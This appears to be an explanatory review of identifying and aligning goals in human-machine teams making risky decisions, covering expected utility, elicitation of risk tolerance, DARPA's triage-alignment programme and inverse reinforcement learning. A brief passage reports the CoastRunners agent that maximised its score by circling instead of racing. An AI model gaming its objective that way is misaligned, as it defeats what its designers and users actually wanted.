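# Identifying Intentions and Aligning Goals in Human-Machine Teams That Make Risky Decisions

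## What human and machine must agree on before a risky decision

In a human-machine team, at least one person and one machine depend on each other to reach a common result, and the machine can recommend or act with some independence. A radiologist who reads X-rays alongside a diagnostic algorithm works in such a team, as does a soldier who searches a town with a drone overhead and a computer suggesting how to enter each building. People work with machines because the two have different weaknesses. *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research from 1940 to 2021 and concluded that machines process large amounts of data consistently but handle rare and highly uncertain cases badly, whereas people adapt quickly to unfamiliar cases but misjudge probabilities.

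The machine's advice and the person's judgement rest on different weightings of possible harms and gains, and neither weighting is visible. Advice that is sensible by the machine's weighting can be bad by the person's, even when both are based on correct facts.

### What makes a decision risky

A decision is risky when its outcomes are uncertain but someone can attach a probability and a consequence to each. A near-certain scratch and a one-in-a-thousand chance of death are both risks, and no one can tell from the probabilities alone which deserves more attention.

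The usual standard for choosing well under risk is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is by the decision-maker's own lights. To score an action $a$, multiply the utility $u$ of each possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

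The decision-maker should take the action with the highest score. The formula sets this as a standard, but it describes actual decisions rather poorly because people often do something else, such as settling for an option that is good enough.

A good decision can have a bad outcome. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) distinguishes the quality of a decision, which depends on the reasoning behind it, from the quality of its outcome, which nobody knew at the time. A searcher who skips protection at a building with a 2% chance of a threat may have decided well even if they get hurt.

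Uncertainty comes from chance in the event (aleatory uncertainty), as with a die about to roll, and from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), as with a die that has already landed under a cup. Gathering information reduces only epistemic uncertainty, and it usually takes time or resources. According to the National Research Council, information is not worth gathering if the decision-maker would make the same choice whatever it turned out to be.

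### One door, two costs

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reduces a reconnaissance mission to a single repeated choice. A person searches a series of buildings, any of which may hold a threat. A drone scans each building and reports a threat level. At the door, the person can deploy an armoured robot, which gives full protection but takes time, or walk in unprotected, which is quick. An advisory program recommends one of these options.

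In their simulation, deploying the armoured robot costs 10 units of time whatever is inside. Walking in costs 10 units of health if a threat is present and nothing if the building is empty. How much a unit of health matters against a unit of time depends on who is choosing. Call the weight on health $w$ and the weight on time $1-w$. These are reward weights, numbers for how much each objective counts in a decision. If the probability of a threat is $p$, walking in has an expected cost of $10wp$, and deploying has a certain cost of $10(1-w)$. Deploying is better when

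$$10wp > 10(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

A searcher with $w = 0.8$ therefore deploys whenever the threat probability is above 0.25, while one with $w = 0.6$ deploys only when it is above 0.67. At $w = 0.5$ the threshold reaches 1, so a searcher who weights health no more heavily than time never gains by deploying, even when certain that a threat is inside. The drone's scan is useless to that searcher because no reading could change the choice.

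Both sources of uncertainty, chance and ignorance, are present here. Chance enters when the simulation places threats at random, at a rate fixed for the whole mission. By the time the searcher reaches the door, the threat is either there or not, and the remaining uncertainty is ignorance, which the scan reduces.

### Instructions, goals, values and intentions

Suppose the searcher's instruction to the advisory program is to get her down the street as fast as possible. Her goal, the result she is trying to bring about, is to search the street and come out unhurt. Her values are what she cares about, as shown by how she trades one good or harm against another; in this task, $w = 0.8$ represents them. Her intention is the specific action she is about to take, such as waiting for the armoured robot at the third door. A program that took the instruction literally would recommend walking into every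 building at any threat level, which would work against her goal, her values and her intention.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a well-known example of this kind of literal obedience. An artificial agent was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Its designers meant the score as a stand-in for racing well, but the agent scored highly while going round in circles and never finished the race.

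Researchers in this field have not settled on a vocabulary, which makes the literature harder to read. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what should be aligned. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, reached much the same conclusion. Bhat and colleagues use "value alignment" to mean a match between two sets of reward weights. Gabriel uses "intention" for what a person really meant by an instruction, which is much broader than the next step that person is about to take.

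When a team faces a choice, its goal alignment is the degree to which its members would rank the available options in the same order if they had the same information. Without that condition, a difference in information could be mistaken for a difference in goals. Two searchers who give their goals the same weights could still disagree about whether to go through a door if only one of them has seen the scan, and changing their priorities would not fix that.

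### The problem of common ground

Human-machine teams work better when they can identify, understand and align their members' goals, values and intentions. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a challenge for designers, because people and machines lack the common ground and shared language that human teammates use to do it. In the search task, identifying means finding out that the searcher's $w$ is about 0.8. Understanding means working out what that value implies at the next door. Aligning means changing something, perhaps the machine's weights, until the searcher and the machine would rank the options the same way. The machine also has to infer intentions that the searcher never voices and make its own clear to her.

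At least in a task this small, the person can learn the machine's weights more easily than the machine can learn hers. An engineer could print out the machine's weights, but the person's aren't written down, and she may never have thought of her caution as a number. The machine must either ask her or use inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates $w$ from her choices.

The point about language has become dated since 2022, because language models now converse fluently. But fluent conversation is not yet enough to establish common ground. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pilot who readily trusts an autopilot with his life but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced his wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot performs a rigid function that he can easily verify, whereas the drone has discretion, so he has to wonder whether it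 recognises the same threats and whether it will help when he needs it. Lyons and colleagues add that members of human teams need to share a goal and also signal that they mean to act on it.

### Adviser, supervised worker, delegate

How much the human and machine must agree on, and which part matters most, depends on the machine's job. In the search task, the machine advises and the searcher decides. If the machine's weights are wrong, she can reject its advice, so the error only wastes her attention unless she follows the advice uncritically. She mainly needs the machine to rank the available options as she would and to give reasons she can check.

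A supervised worker acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. Bhat and colleagues note that most earlier research on robots and value alignment assumed this arrangement. Intentions matter most here, because a supervisor can stop only the action she sees coming. Learning the machine's priorities after it had sent the searcher's colleagues through doors would be of little use.

A delegate decides without anyone checking each choice, so its values have to match the person's in every situation it is likely to meet. The stakes are higher when mistakes are permanent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility and the severity of a failure among the features of a task that should govern how freely people delegate it. Sending a person through a door unprotected could cause severe harm that can't be undone.

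Designers choose the machine's role, and its ability does not dictate their choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this case with a finer, five-level scale named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On that scale, a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action.

People also seem to look for different things in different roles. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, with replies from three AI advisers. They built the replies from each participant's answers to a values questionnaire. The first adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, the second matched only the decision, and the third matched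 the reasons but recommended the opposite decision. Participants most often chose to ask the third adviser, picking it 40% of the time, 8 to 10 percentage points more than either of the others.

That preference weakened in new tasks, where an adviser might consult, draft a message for review or act on the person's behalf. The balance moved about 13 points toward the adviser that matched on both counts, although no adviser was consistently the favourite. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. The tasks were hypothetical and about ordinary life, so we can infer little from these percentages about a searcher at a door. Still, participants did not automatically let an adviser act for them, even when it was made to fit their values.

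Most experiments on human-AI teams study AI advisers. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, classified 54 of these experiments and found that the AI advised others in 32 and managed others in 2, while humans managed in 20. They doubt that findings transfer freely between teams organised so differently, which is a good reason to be cautious about using results on AI advisers to justify delegating decisions to an AI.

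### Trust, reliance and delegation

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. These goals are the person's own, so a machine can be perfectly accurate about threats and still not deserve a searcher's trust if it would sacrifice her health to save time.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's advice, whatever the operator's attitude to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators can also rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and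 See contrast this case with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

Delegation means giving the machine, or another agent, the authority to decide. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, and notes that today's AI agents work from vague instructions, which leave them a lot of discretion about how to carry it out. For Tomašev and colleagues, delegation also involves responsibility and accountability for the result. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes first-order decisions, such as which path to take at a fork in a trail, from second-order decisions about how to choose, such as whether to follow a rule or leave the choice to someone else. People often make the second-order decision before they reach the fork. This distinction helps separate reliance from delegation,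 since the searcher relies on advice at a particular door but delegates before she enters the street, without knowing what the scans will show.

Turek (2024) describes a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that develops algorithms for battlefield triage and treats trust as the willingness to delegate difficult decisions to them. Willingness is easier to observe than an attitude. But a medic might think highly of an algorithm and still refuse to delegate because she will be held responsible for any deaths, and her refusal would count as distrust under this definition.

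### Where misaligned goals stay hidden

The searcher, with $w = 0.8$, now works with a machine whose weight on health is 0.6. Both see the same scan and minimise expected cost.

| Threat probability | Searcher ($w = 0.8$): walk in / deploy | Machine ($w = 0.6$): walk in / deploy | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 / 2, so walk in | 0.6 / 4, so walk in | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4 / 2, so deploy | 3 / 4, so walk in | No |
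| 0.9 | 7.2 / 2, so deploy | 5.4 / 4, so deploy | Yes |

The searcher and the machine disagree only when the threat probability is between 0.25 and 0.67. Below that range neither would use the armoured robot, and above it both would. The simulated drone's readings cluster around 0.1 when a building is empty and around 0.9 when it holds a threat. If the team treats those readings as the threat probability, few should fall within the range, and the searcher and machine could clear one building after another without disagreeing.

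A record like that is weak evidence of shared goals. Anyone with a health weight between about 0.53 and 0.91 makes the same two choices at readings of 0.1 and 0.9, and that range includes people with very different attitudes to getting hurt. Their choices can differ when the readings are less informative. If the drone fails and the team knows only that half the buildings hold threats, every building falls inside the band where these people can disagree.

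The range of threat probabilities over which the two disagree also widens as their weights move apart. A machine with a health weight of 0.5 or less never does better by deploying, so it disagrees with this searcher at every threat probability from 0.25 to 1. In that case, more danger means more conflict. This fits the simulation results of Bhat and colleagues, in which mismatched weights harmed trust little when threats were rare but a lot when they were common.

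It can still be rational for a searcher to delegate to a machine whose weights differ from hers. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, proved that being willing to delegate every decision requires near-perfect alignment of values. Delegating one kind of decision can be rational with much less alignment if the machine has more accurate beliefs or better options. Suppose that in the search task half the buildings hold threats and the searcher has no scan. By her own weights, her expected loss per building is 2 if she deploys everywhere and 4 if she walks in, so she deploys. If the machine with $w = 0.6$ decides instead and has sensors that detect every threat, it deploys only where there is a threat, and her average loss falls to 1. Without the sensors, the same machine has her walk in everywhere, and her expected loss is 4, twice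 what it would be if she decided alone.

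## Asking people for their goals and their tolerance of risk

The searcher and the machine can agree at the door even if they weigh their goals differently, so someone should ask the searcher what she wants before the mission starts. Designers should first decide whose goals the machine will serve, then find out what nobody on the team may trade away, and then measure how the person trades off everything else.

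### Whose goals count

Several people have a stake in what happens at the door. The searcher could get hurt, her commander may need the street cleared by noon so that ambulances can use it, and the residents want to stay safe. In triage, a medic decides which casualties to treat first, and the casualties' survival depends on that choice.

It is usually better to divide the questions among team members than to ask everyone the same ones and average the answers. If the searcher's weight on health is 0.8 and her commander's is 0.6, the average is 0.7, and the machine would recommend the armoured robot above a threat probability of 0.43. At 0.35 it would advise the searcher to walk in unprotected, which she doesn't want, and at 0.5 it would recommend the robot, which takes time that the commander wants to save. Instead, the commander could set the deadline, because he answers for the mission,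 and the searcher could say how much of the available time she would spend on her own safety. Dividing the questions this way means deciding who has authority over what, and designers can't settle that with a questionnaire.

What an interviewer should ask also depends on whether the person or the machine will act. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies showing that people don't always judge humans and AI systems the same way. This challenges the assumption in much alignment research that a machine should do what a person would do in its place. A medic might forgive herself for treating a friend first but object to a machine that did so. If the machine will act alone, the interviewer should ask her both what she would do and what the machine ought to do.

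### Limits before trade-offs

A firm limit is one that a person won't cross for any gain. The searcher might refuse to enter any building that the drone can't see into, however far behind schedule she is. Designers shouldn't represent a limit as a very heavy weight, because other factors can still outweigh it. With a weight on health of 0.99, the expected-cost formula still favours walking in unprotected when the threat probability is below about 1%. An interviewer can tell a limit from a strong preference by asking whether the person would give way for larger and larger gains. If the searcher would enter the unseen building to save an hour, her refusal is only a strong preference.

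Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose a street has 12 buildings and the armoured robot takes 10 units of time at each door. A rule against ever going in unprotected then means the mission takes 120 units. The team cannot follow that rule and also meet a deadline of 100 units, and it should find that out before it sets off.

People differ in how strictly they follow rules. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a way of matching language models to personal attributes, defines "protocol focus" as a tendency to follow a rule without making exceptions for circumstances. Someone with high protocol focus follows the rule even when doing so seems to waste time or cause unhappiness. Two medics can therefore endorse the same written protocol but want a machine to act differently when the protocol doesn't suit the situation.

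### Sliders, paired choices and gambles

The quickest way to measure a trade-off is a slider. The searcher drags a marker between "time" and "health" and leaves it at 80% health. This number means nothing until someone fixes the units. If the designer had counted an injury as 20 smaller units of health instead of 10, the same searcher, with the same threshold of 0.25 for using the robot, would have a weight of 0.67 on health, not 0.8. She is unlikely to work out this conversion while using the slider.

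The quality of ratings also depends on how concrete the rated item is. *Single-rater reliability of a three-dimensional instrument for decision-making in tertiary triage* tested ratings of written intensive-care cases. Ratings of a patient's chance of survival and likely length of stay had good validity and reliability, but ratings of "respect for autonomy" did not.

Paired choices avoid the problem of units because the person compares two complete options. Each answer rules out a range of weights. If the searcher would deploy the robot at a threat probability of 0.5, her weight on health must be above 0.67. If she would walk in at 0.2, that weight must be below 0.83. If she would also deploy the robot at 0.3, the weight must be between 0.77 and 0.83.

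*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes useful checks on this method, including repeating a question, reversing the order of the options, and offering a pair in which one option is better on every count. In the paper, language-model agents made the choices in the roles of patient, physician and operations manager, so the results are not evidence of how people choose, but an interviewer could use the same checks with people. The interviewer can also leave some pairs out when estimating the weight and see whether it predicts the person's choices in those pairs.

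The standard gamble, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, gives a more exact answer. It uses three outcomes. For the searcher, the best is getting through the door unhurt with no delay, the worst is an injury, and the one in between is a delay of 10 units. The interviewer sets the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0.

The interviewer offers her a choice between the certain delay and a door with a probability $q$ of a threat, and then varies $q$. At 0.1 she walks in and at 0.5 she takes the delay. At 0.25 she can't choose between them, so the two options must have the same expected utility:

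$$u(\text{delay}) = 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75$$

The delay lowers the value of the best outcome by 0.25, and an injury lowers it by 1. An injury is therefore four times as bad for her as the delay, so $w/(1-w) = 4$ and $w = 0.8$.

To find a certainty equivalent, the interviewer holds the gamble fixed and varies the certain option. Suppose one route to the street has an even chance of no delay or a delay of 20 units, an average of 10. If the searcher would accept a certain delay of up to 12 units to avoid the gamble, her certainty equivalent is 12, and she is averse to risk about delays. Someone neutral about risk would accept at most 10, and someone who liked a gamble would accept only a shorter delay. This tolerance of risk is separate from her weight on health. A machine given only $w = 0.8$ would treat every unit of delay as equally bad and recommend the uncertain route too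 often.

Triage researchers describe similar trade-offs in other terms. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) sums up a decision-maker's priorities in one cost ratio, which is how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer a patient unnecessarily. A clinician could also name a threshold, the probability of an emergency above which she would refer the patient. If the cost ratio is $r$, the threshold should be $1/(1+r)$, so a ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 0.2. *Triage effectiveness*, which proposes a measure of how well triage works, objects that such thresholds are subjective. Subjectivity is a flaw in a measure for comparing triage systems, but not in an interview meant to find out what one person cares about.

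Of these methods, the standard gamble produces the number with the clearest meaning, but it is the strangest to answer. The searcher has to imagine finding a delay and a one-in-four chance of injury equally bad, and she has to give the 25% its correct weight, which people often fail to do. Paired choices are easier but take more questions to reach the same precision. A slider is probably good enough for a first guess that the other methods then correct.

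### Writing down a commander's intent

Commanders rarely express their goals and tolerance of risk as numbers. They write a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should produce, so that subordinates can improvise when the plan fails. Under US joint doctrine, it also covers where the commander will accept risk. Klein (1998) identified seven kinds of information that people use to communicate intent: the purpose of the task, the desired outcome, the steps of the plan, the reasons for the plan, the decisions that may come up, the outcomes to avoid and the constraints.

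For the search task, a commander might write: "Clear the street by noon so that ambulances can use it. Accept delay rather than injury unless we are about to miss noon. Nobody enters a building the drone can't see into." If the ambulances take another road, the searcher knows from this that the deadline no longer matters, which no slider could convey. But the commander hasn't defined how close to noon "about to miss" is, and a machine needs a number for that.

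Commanders also leave a lot unsaid. A commander who orders troops to capture a hill may also expect them to do little damage. Shattuck and Woods (2000) gave company commanders a battalion order that included the battalion commander's intent, then changed the situation and compared what they did with what he had intended. Their actions matched his intent in only 34% of cases. The officers were reading an order from their own kind of organisation, so a designer shouldn't assume that a machine will do better with the same order.

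One way to check is to surprise both the commander and the machine. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* used a computer test that could be adapted for this. Participants read a mission statement and a commander's intent, then work through 18 scenes. In each scene, they read a description, watch a video that either fits or contradicts it, and have 105 seconds to type a plan. A designer could give the commander and the machine the same scenes and see where their plans differ.

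### Why DARPA chose triage

Scenario tests can also measure how a person decides in general. The most detailed example comes from In the Moment, the DARPA programme that Turek described. When launching it, DARPA (2022) noted that two seasoned military leaders might make different decisions in the same situation. The programme looks for "difficult domains", where trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and people must choose under uncertainty and time pressure with too few resources.

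Triage after a mass-casualty event fits this description well. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, give the example of the Las Vegas shooting in October 2017, after which Sunrise Hospital received more than 200 people with penetrating gunshot wounds and a small team sorted them over several hours with minimal resources. Triage is also convenient for measurement. A medic's choices can show her priorities in cases where competent medics disagree, though they mostly show her skill when there is a right answer.

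The researchers went through several sets of attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), an early product of this work, labelled 62 triage scenarios with six of them, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that people with more moral merit should get more help. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe a later evaluation that used four:

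| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | The medic gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | The medic gives priority to patients with closer ties to her own military unit |
| Personal safety | The medic puts her own safety first when triage exposes her to danger |
| Search or stay | The medic goes looking for more casualties and leaves the ones she is treating |

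Of these attributes, personal safety is the closest to the searcher's weight on health. But attribute scores and reward weights are different kinds of numbers. If a medic scores high on affiliation focus, we still don't know how much worse a stranger's wound must be before she treats him first.

### Writing and scoring a probe

Seawaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values* reports that the team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN planned to interview medical professionals and first responders about how they make tough trade-offs, and to design scenarios from what they learned. A second contractor, Soar Technology, wrote scenarios that each present a series of events facing a combat medic. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains that each series contains probes, which are questions about what the medic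 would do next. One probe presents two casualties and five possible actions, and is meant to measure how strongly a person favours saving the most lives.

Every answer to a probe has a score. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the programme's data. After an attack on a remote base, a medic must choose between a soldier from her own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. Treating the soldier scores 100 for "ingroup bias", an earlier name for much the same thing as affiliation focus, and treating the enemy scores 10. In another scenario, a patient who set off a bomb is bleeding massively and his victim is bleeding moderately, and a medic with a high merit focus treats the victim first.

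A single answer is weak evidence of why a person chose it. A medic who treats her own soldier may think internal injuries are more urgent than a thigh wound, but the probe would still give her a score of 100. Cohn and colleagues had a related problem when participants didn't understand a scenario well enough to apply their usual strategy. The researchers added an estimate of injury severity, calculated from the patient's visible vital signs, so the choice would depend less on medical guesswork.

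Averaging the scores loses information too. Two medics can both average 50 on affiliation focus even if one always chooses moderately and the other swings between 0 and 100 depending on the case. Cohn and colleagues therefore describe each person with a probability distribution. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump at each observed score and adds the humps into a curve. When they used single numbers instead, the scores for how well machines matched their targets clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for machines they had built to match perfectly.

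Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, but chose to use fewer. In a trial with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, about 12 probes per attribute were too few.

The eventual solution was calibration. A larger group of people first answers both simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios, which shows how people with a given attribute tend to answer each probe. For example, if 80% of people with a strong preference for saving the most lives pick a certain action, and 40% of people with a weak preference do, then a newcomer who picks it is twice as likely to have the strong preference as the weak one, assuming the two groups are equally common. A few informative probes like this can replace many less informative ones. With calibration, the scores also no longer depend on experts deciding in advance what each choice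 reveals.

### How well the scores hold up

Cohn and colleagues also gave participants psychometric questionnaires, which measured traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules, and correlated the results with the attributes they had proposed. This check is sensible because a medic who defers to rules on a questionnaire should also defer to them in a scenario. But the results they present from their three studies cover how participants clustered and whom they trusted, not how strong those correlations were. The first study, in which participants fell into distinct clusters, had only ten people.

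Scores for the preference for saving the most lives were useful, but scores for the preference for patients who would recover a good quality of life predicted trust weakly or inconsistently. Calibration improved these results, but the team showed this by rescoring data it had already analysed, so the improvement needs to be confirmed in new participants.

Answering questions at a desk is very different from triage under fire. DARPA's *In the Moment* gives this difference as the reason for building virtual-reality scenes, which recreate some of the pressures of a real emergency. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military personnel, including 52 combat medics, and report on 64 participants. In the open scenes, participants' assessment scores predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, the tagging of casualties, proximity and responses to a threat. The finding suggests that the attributes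 carry over from the desk to a freer setting, but McVay and colleagues don't give effect sizes, so the link could be strong or weak.

The UK has repeated the exercise. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes trials in October 2025 that measured medics' attributes in desktop scenarios before moving to virtual reality. The account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

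### When the answers mislead

Suppose the searcher sets her weight on health at 0.8 and then walks unprotected through a door with a threat probability of 0.5. By her own weight, she should have used the robot. She may have misread the scan, or she may not have been using anything like a weight. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. People valued patients' attributes to different degrees and also decided in different ways, often using shortcuts to simplify the choice. A person who compares ages first, and stops there if the gap is large, doesn't trade age against other attributes at a fixed rate.

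Some people may not be able to explain their choices at all. In *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders and the Identified Factors*, responders ranked "gut instinct" among the most important factors in mass-casualty triage, along with the patient's neurological and cardiovascular condition and available resources. When the weights a person states conflict with her choices, the interviewer should show her both and ask which she stands by. Her considered answer may be better than her hurried choice or only sound better.

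Answers also change with the wording of the question. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described by lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble that would save 200 on average, but only 22% chose the certain option when the same options were described by deaths. An interviewer can guard against this by describing going through a door both as a 25% chance of injury and as a 75% chance of getting through unhurt. If the searcher's answers differ, the interviewer should report a range of weights.

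People sometimes replace the goal they were given with one of their own, as participants in a delegation experiment did. A searcher told to save time may decide that her real job is to keep her partner safe, and the interviewer will then measure how well she pursues a goal that nobody wrote down. The interviewer can easily catch this by asking her to state the goal in her own words before and after the task.

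### Attributes that a machine perhaps shouldn't copy

An army or hospital may not want a machine to have a particular tendency, even if the tendency is real, stable and easy to measure. In the probe about the soldier and the enemy, medics are told that the rules of engagement require them to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. A medic who picks the soldier out of loyalty scores 100 but breaks this rule. *ALIGN* describes favouring one's own group as a lack of fairness. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment among wounded soldiers, which seems to rule out merit focus too.

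The argument for copying such attributes anyway is that triage has no right answer. If experts disagree, a designer who overrules a medic is only imposing another opinion, and the medic may refuse to delegate to a machine that decides differently from her. This argument is much stronger for some attributes than for others. Competent medics can reasonably disagree about whether to search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have, but the law has largely settled whether to treat an enemy's worse wound first.

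The programme responds mostly with procedural safeguards. It set out to copy trusted decision-makers, and choosing whom to copy screens out some unwanted preferences, although a trusted medic can still favour her own unit. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) says that experts in ethics, law and social effects will advise throughout the research, and that Turek expected humans to be able to override the algorithm. The override now looks like a weaker safeguard. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes the phase that began in April 2025 as aiming at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which no person oversees the decision. According to DARPA's *When should machines decide*, the researchers are still exploring which human characteristics matter most.

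An institution can settle part of this itself by fixing the machine's affiliation focus and merit focus at neutral for everyone. Each medic's answers would then set only the attributes on which the institution accepts disagreement. Measuring a medic's affiliation focus would still be useful, because it would show her in advance which patients she and the machine are likely to disagree about.

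## Inferring a person's goals from their choices

A machine that works beside the searcher can check her interview answers against what she does at each door, and learn from her choices without taking up her time with questions. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function behind a person's behaviour. A reward function scores outcomes, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts from one and looks for behaviour that earns a high score.

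A machine can use the same reasoning to work out an intention, such as which building the searcher is heading for. Her intention may change every minute, but her reward weights should last at least as long as the mission.

### From one choice to a belief about goals

The machine starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. It predicts how a person with each goal would act, observes what the person does, and then raises the probability of the goals that made this action likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For a candidate weight $w$ and an observed action $a$,

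$$P(w \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(a \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

The prediction, $P(a \mid w)$, needs a model of how people choose. If the machine assumed that the searcher always took the best option by her own weights, a single slip would rule out her true goal for good. Most methods therefore assume that people choose noisily and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the version that Bhat and colleagues use, the probability of choosing action $a$ over the alternative $a'$ is

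$$p = \frac{e^{\kappa E[R(a)]}}{e^{\kappa E[R(a)]} + e^{\kappa E[R(a')]}}$$

Here $E[R(a)]$ is the expected reward of the action, which in the search task is the negative of its expected cost. The rationality coefficient, $\kappa$, sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose the machine considers only $w = 0.8$ and $w = 0.6$, assigns each a probability of 0.5, and sets $\kappa$ at 1. The searcher reaches a building with a threat probability of 0.5. If her weight is 0.8, walking in has an expected cost of 4 and deploying the armoured robot costs 2, so she walks in with probability 0.12. If her weight is 0.6, the costs are 3 and 4, so she walks in with probability 0.73. If she walks in without having heard any advice, the machine raises the probability of $w = 0.6$ from 0.5 to 0.86. If she deploys the robot instead, it raises the probability of $w = 0.8$ from 0.5 to 0.77.

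The machine learns much less than this from most buildings. At a threat probability of 0.1, walking in is the better choice under both candidate values of $w$, so seeing her walk in raises the probability of $w = 0.6$ only to 0.56. At 0.9, deploying the robot is better under both values, so seeing her deploy it raises the probability of $w = 0.8$ only to 0.55.

At $\kappa = 0$, the model treats her choices as random, so the machine learns nothing from them. At $\kappa = 5$, one unadvised walk-in would raise $w$ from 0.6 to above 0.999, so a cautious searcher who slipped once would look bold. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found in simulations that a robot learned best when it expected an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expected perfect choices did worse because many different reward functions predicted the same best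 path. Doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ has no natural scale and designers have to fit it to real choices.

*High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to intentions. In its example, people and robots who cannot talk to each other share subtasks after a disaster, such as searching areas, treating the injured and evacuating unsafe places. The robot sees only where the person goes. After each move, it updates the probability that the person is pursuing each remaining subtask, based on how likely the move would be if they were. Finished subtasks get a probability of zero. The robot then picks the action with the best average result across the person's possible intentions, so it can start helping before it is certain what the person intends.

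Lin and colleagues tested their method numerically, but there is also some evidence from a behavioural experiment with people. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018), a robot predicted its partner's next goal from the partner's motion and replanned as it went. Teams with this robot performed better than teams with one that didn't adapt, both by objective measures and in the participants' judgement, and participants preferred working with it.

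### When the person has already heard advice

In the search task, the machine usually makes a recommendation before the searcher chooses, so her choice depends on her trust as well as her goals. Bhat and colleagues allow for this with a simple rule. If $t$ is her trust, between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the chance that she would have chosen the recommended action unaided, then

$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,p \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = (1-t)(1-p)$$

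In other words, she follows the advice on trust with probability $t$. Otherwise she decides for herself, and may still pick the recommended action.

Suppose the threat probability in the same building is 0.5 and the machine advises her to walk in unprotected. The two weights are again equally likely at first, and $\kappa$ is 1.

| Trust $t$ | Chance she accepts if $w = 0.8$ | Chance she accepts if $w = 0.6$ | Probability of $w = 0.6$ after she accepts | Probability of $w = 0.8$ after she refuses |
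|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

A trusting person's compliance reveals little about her goals. At $t = 0.9$, the searcher will probably accept the advice whatever weight she puts on health, so the machine would have to see about 28 such acceptances to learn as much as it would from seeing her walk in once without advice.

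A refusal is equally informative at every level of trust below 1, because the factor $(1-t)$ appears in the probability of refusing under both weights and cancels in Bayes' rule. But refusals become rarer as trust grows. If the two weights are equally likely, refusals would occur at about 29% of such buildings when $t = 0.5$ and at about 6% when $t = 0.9$.

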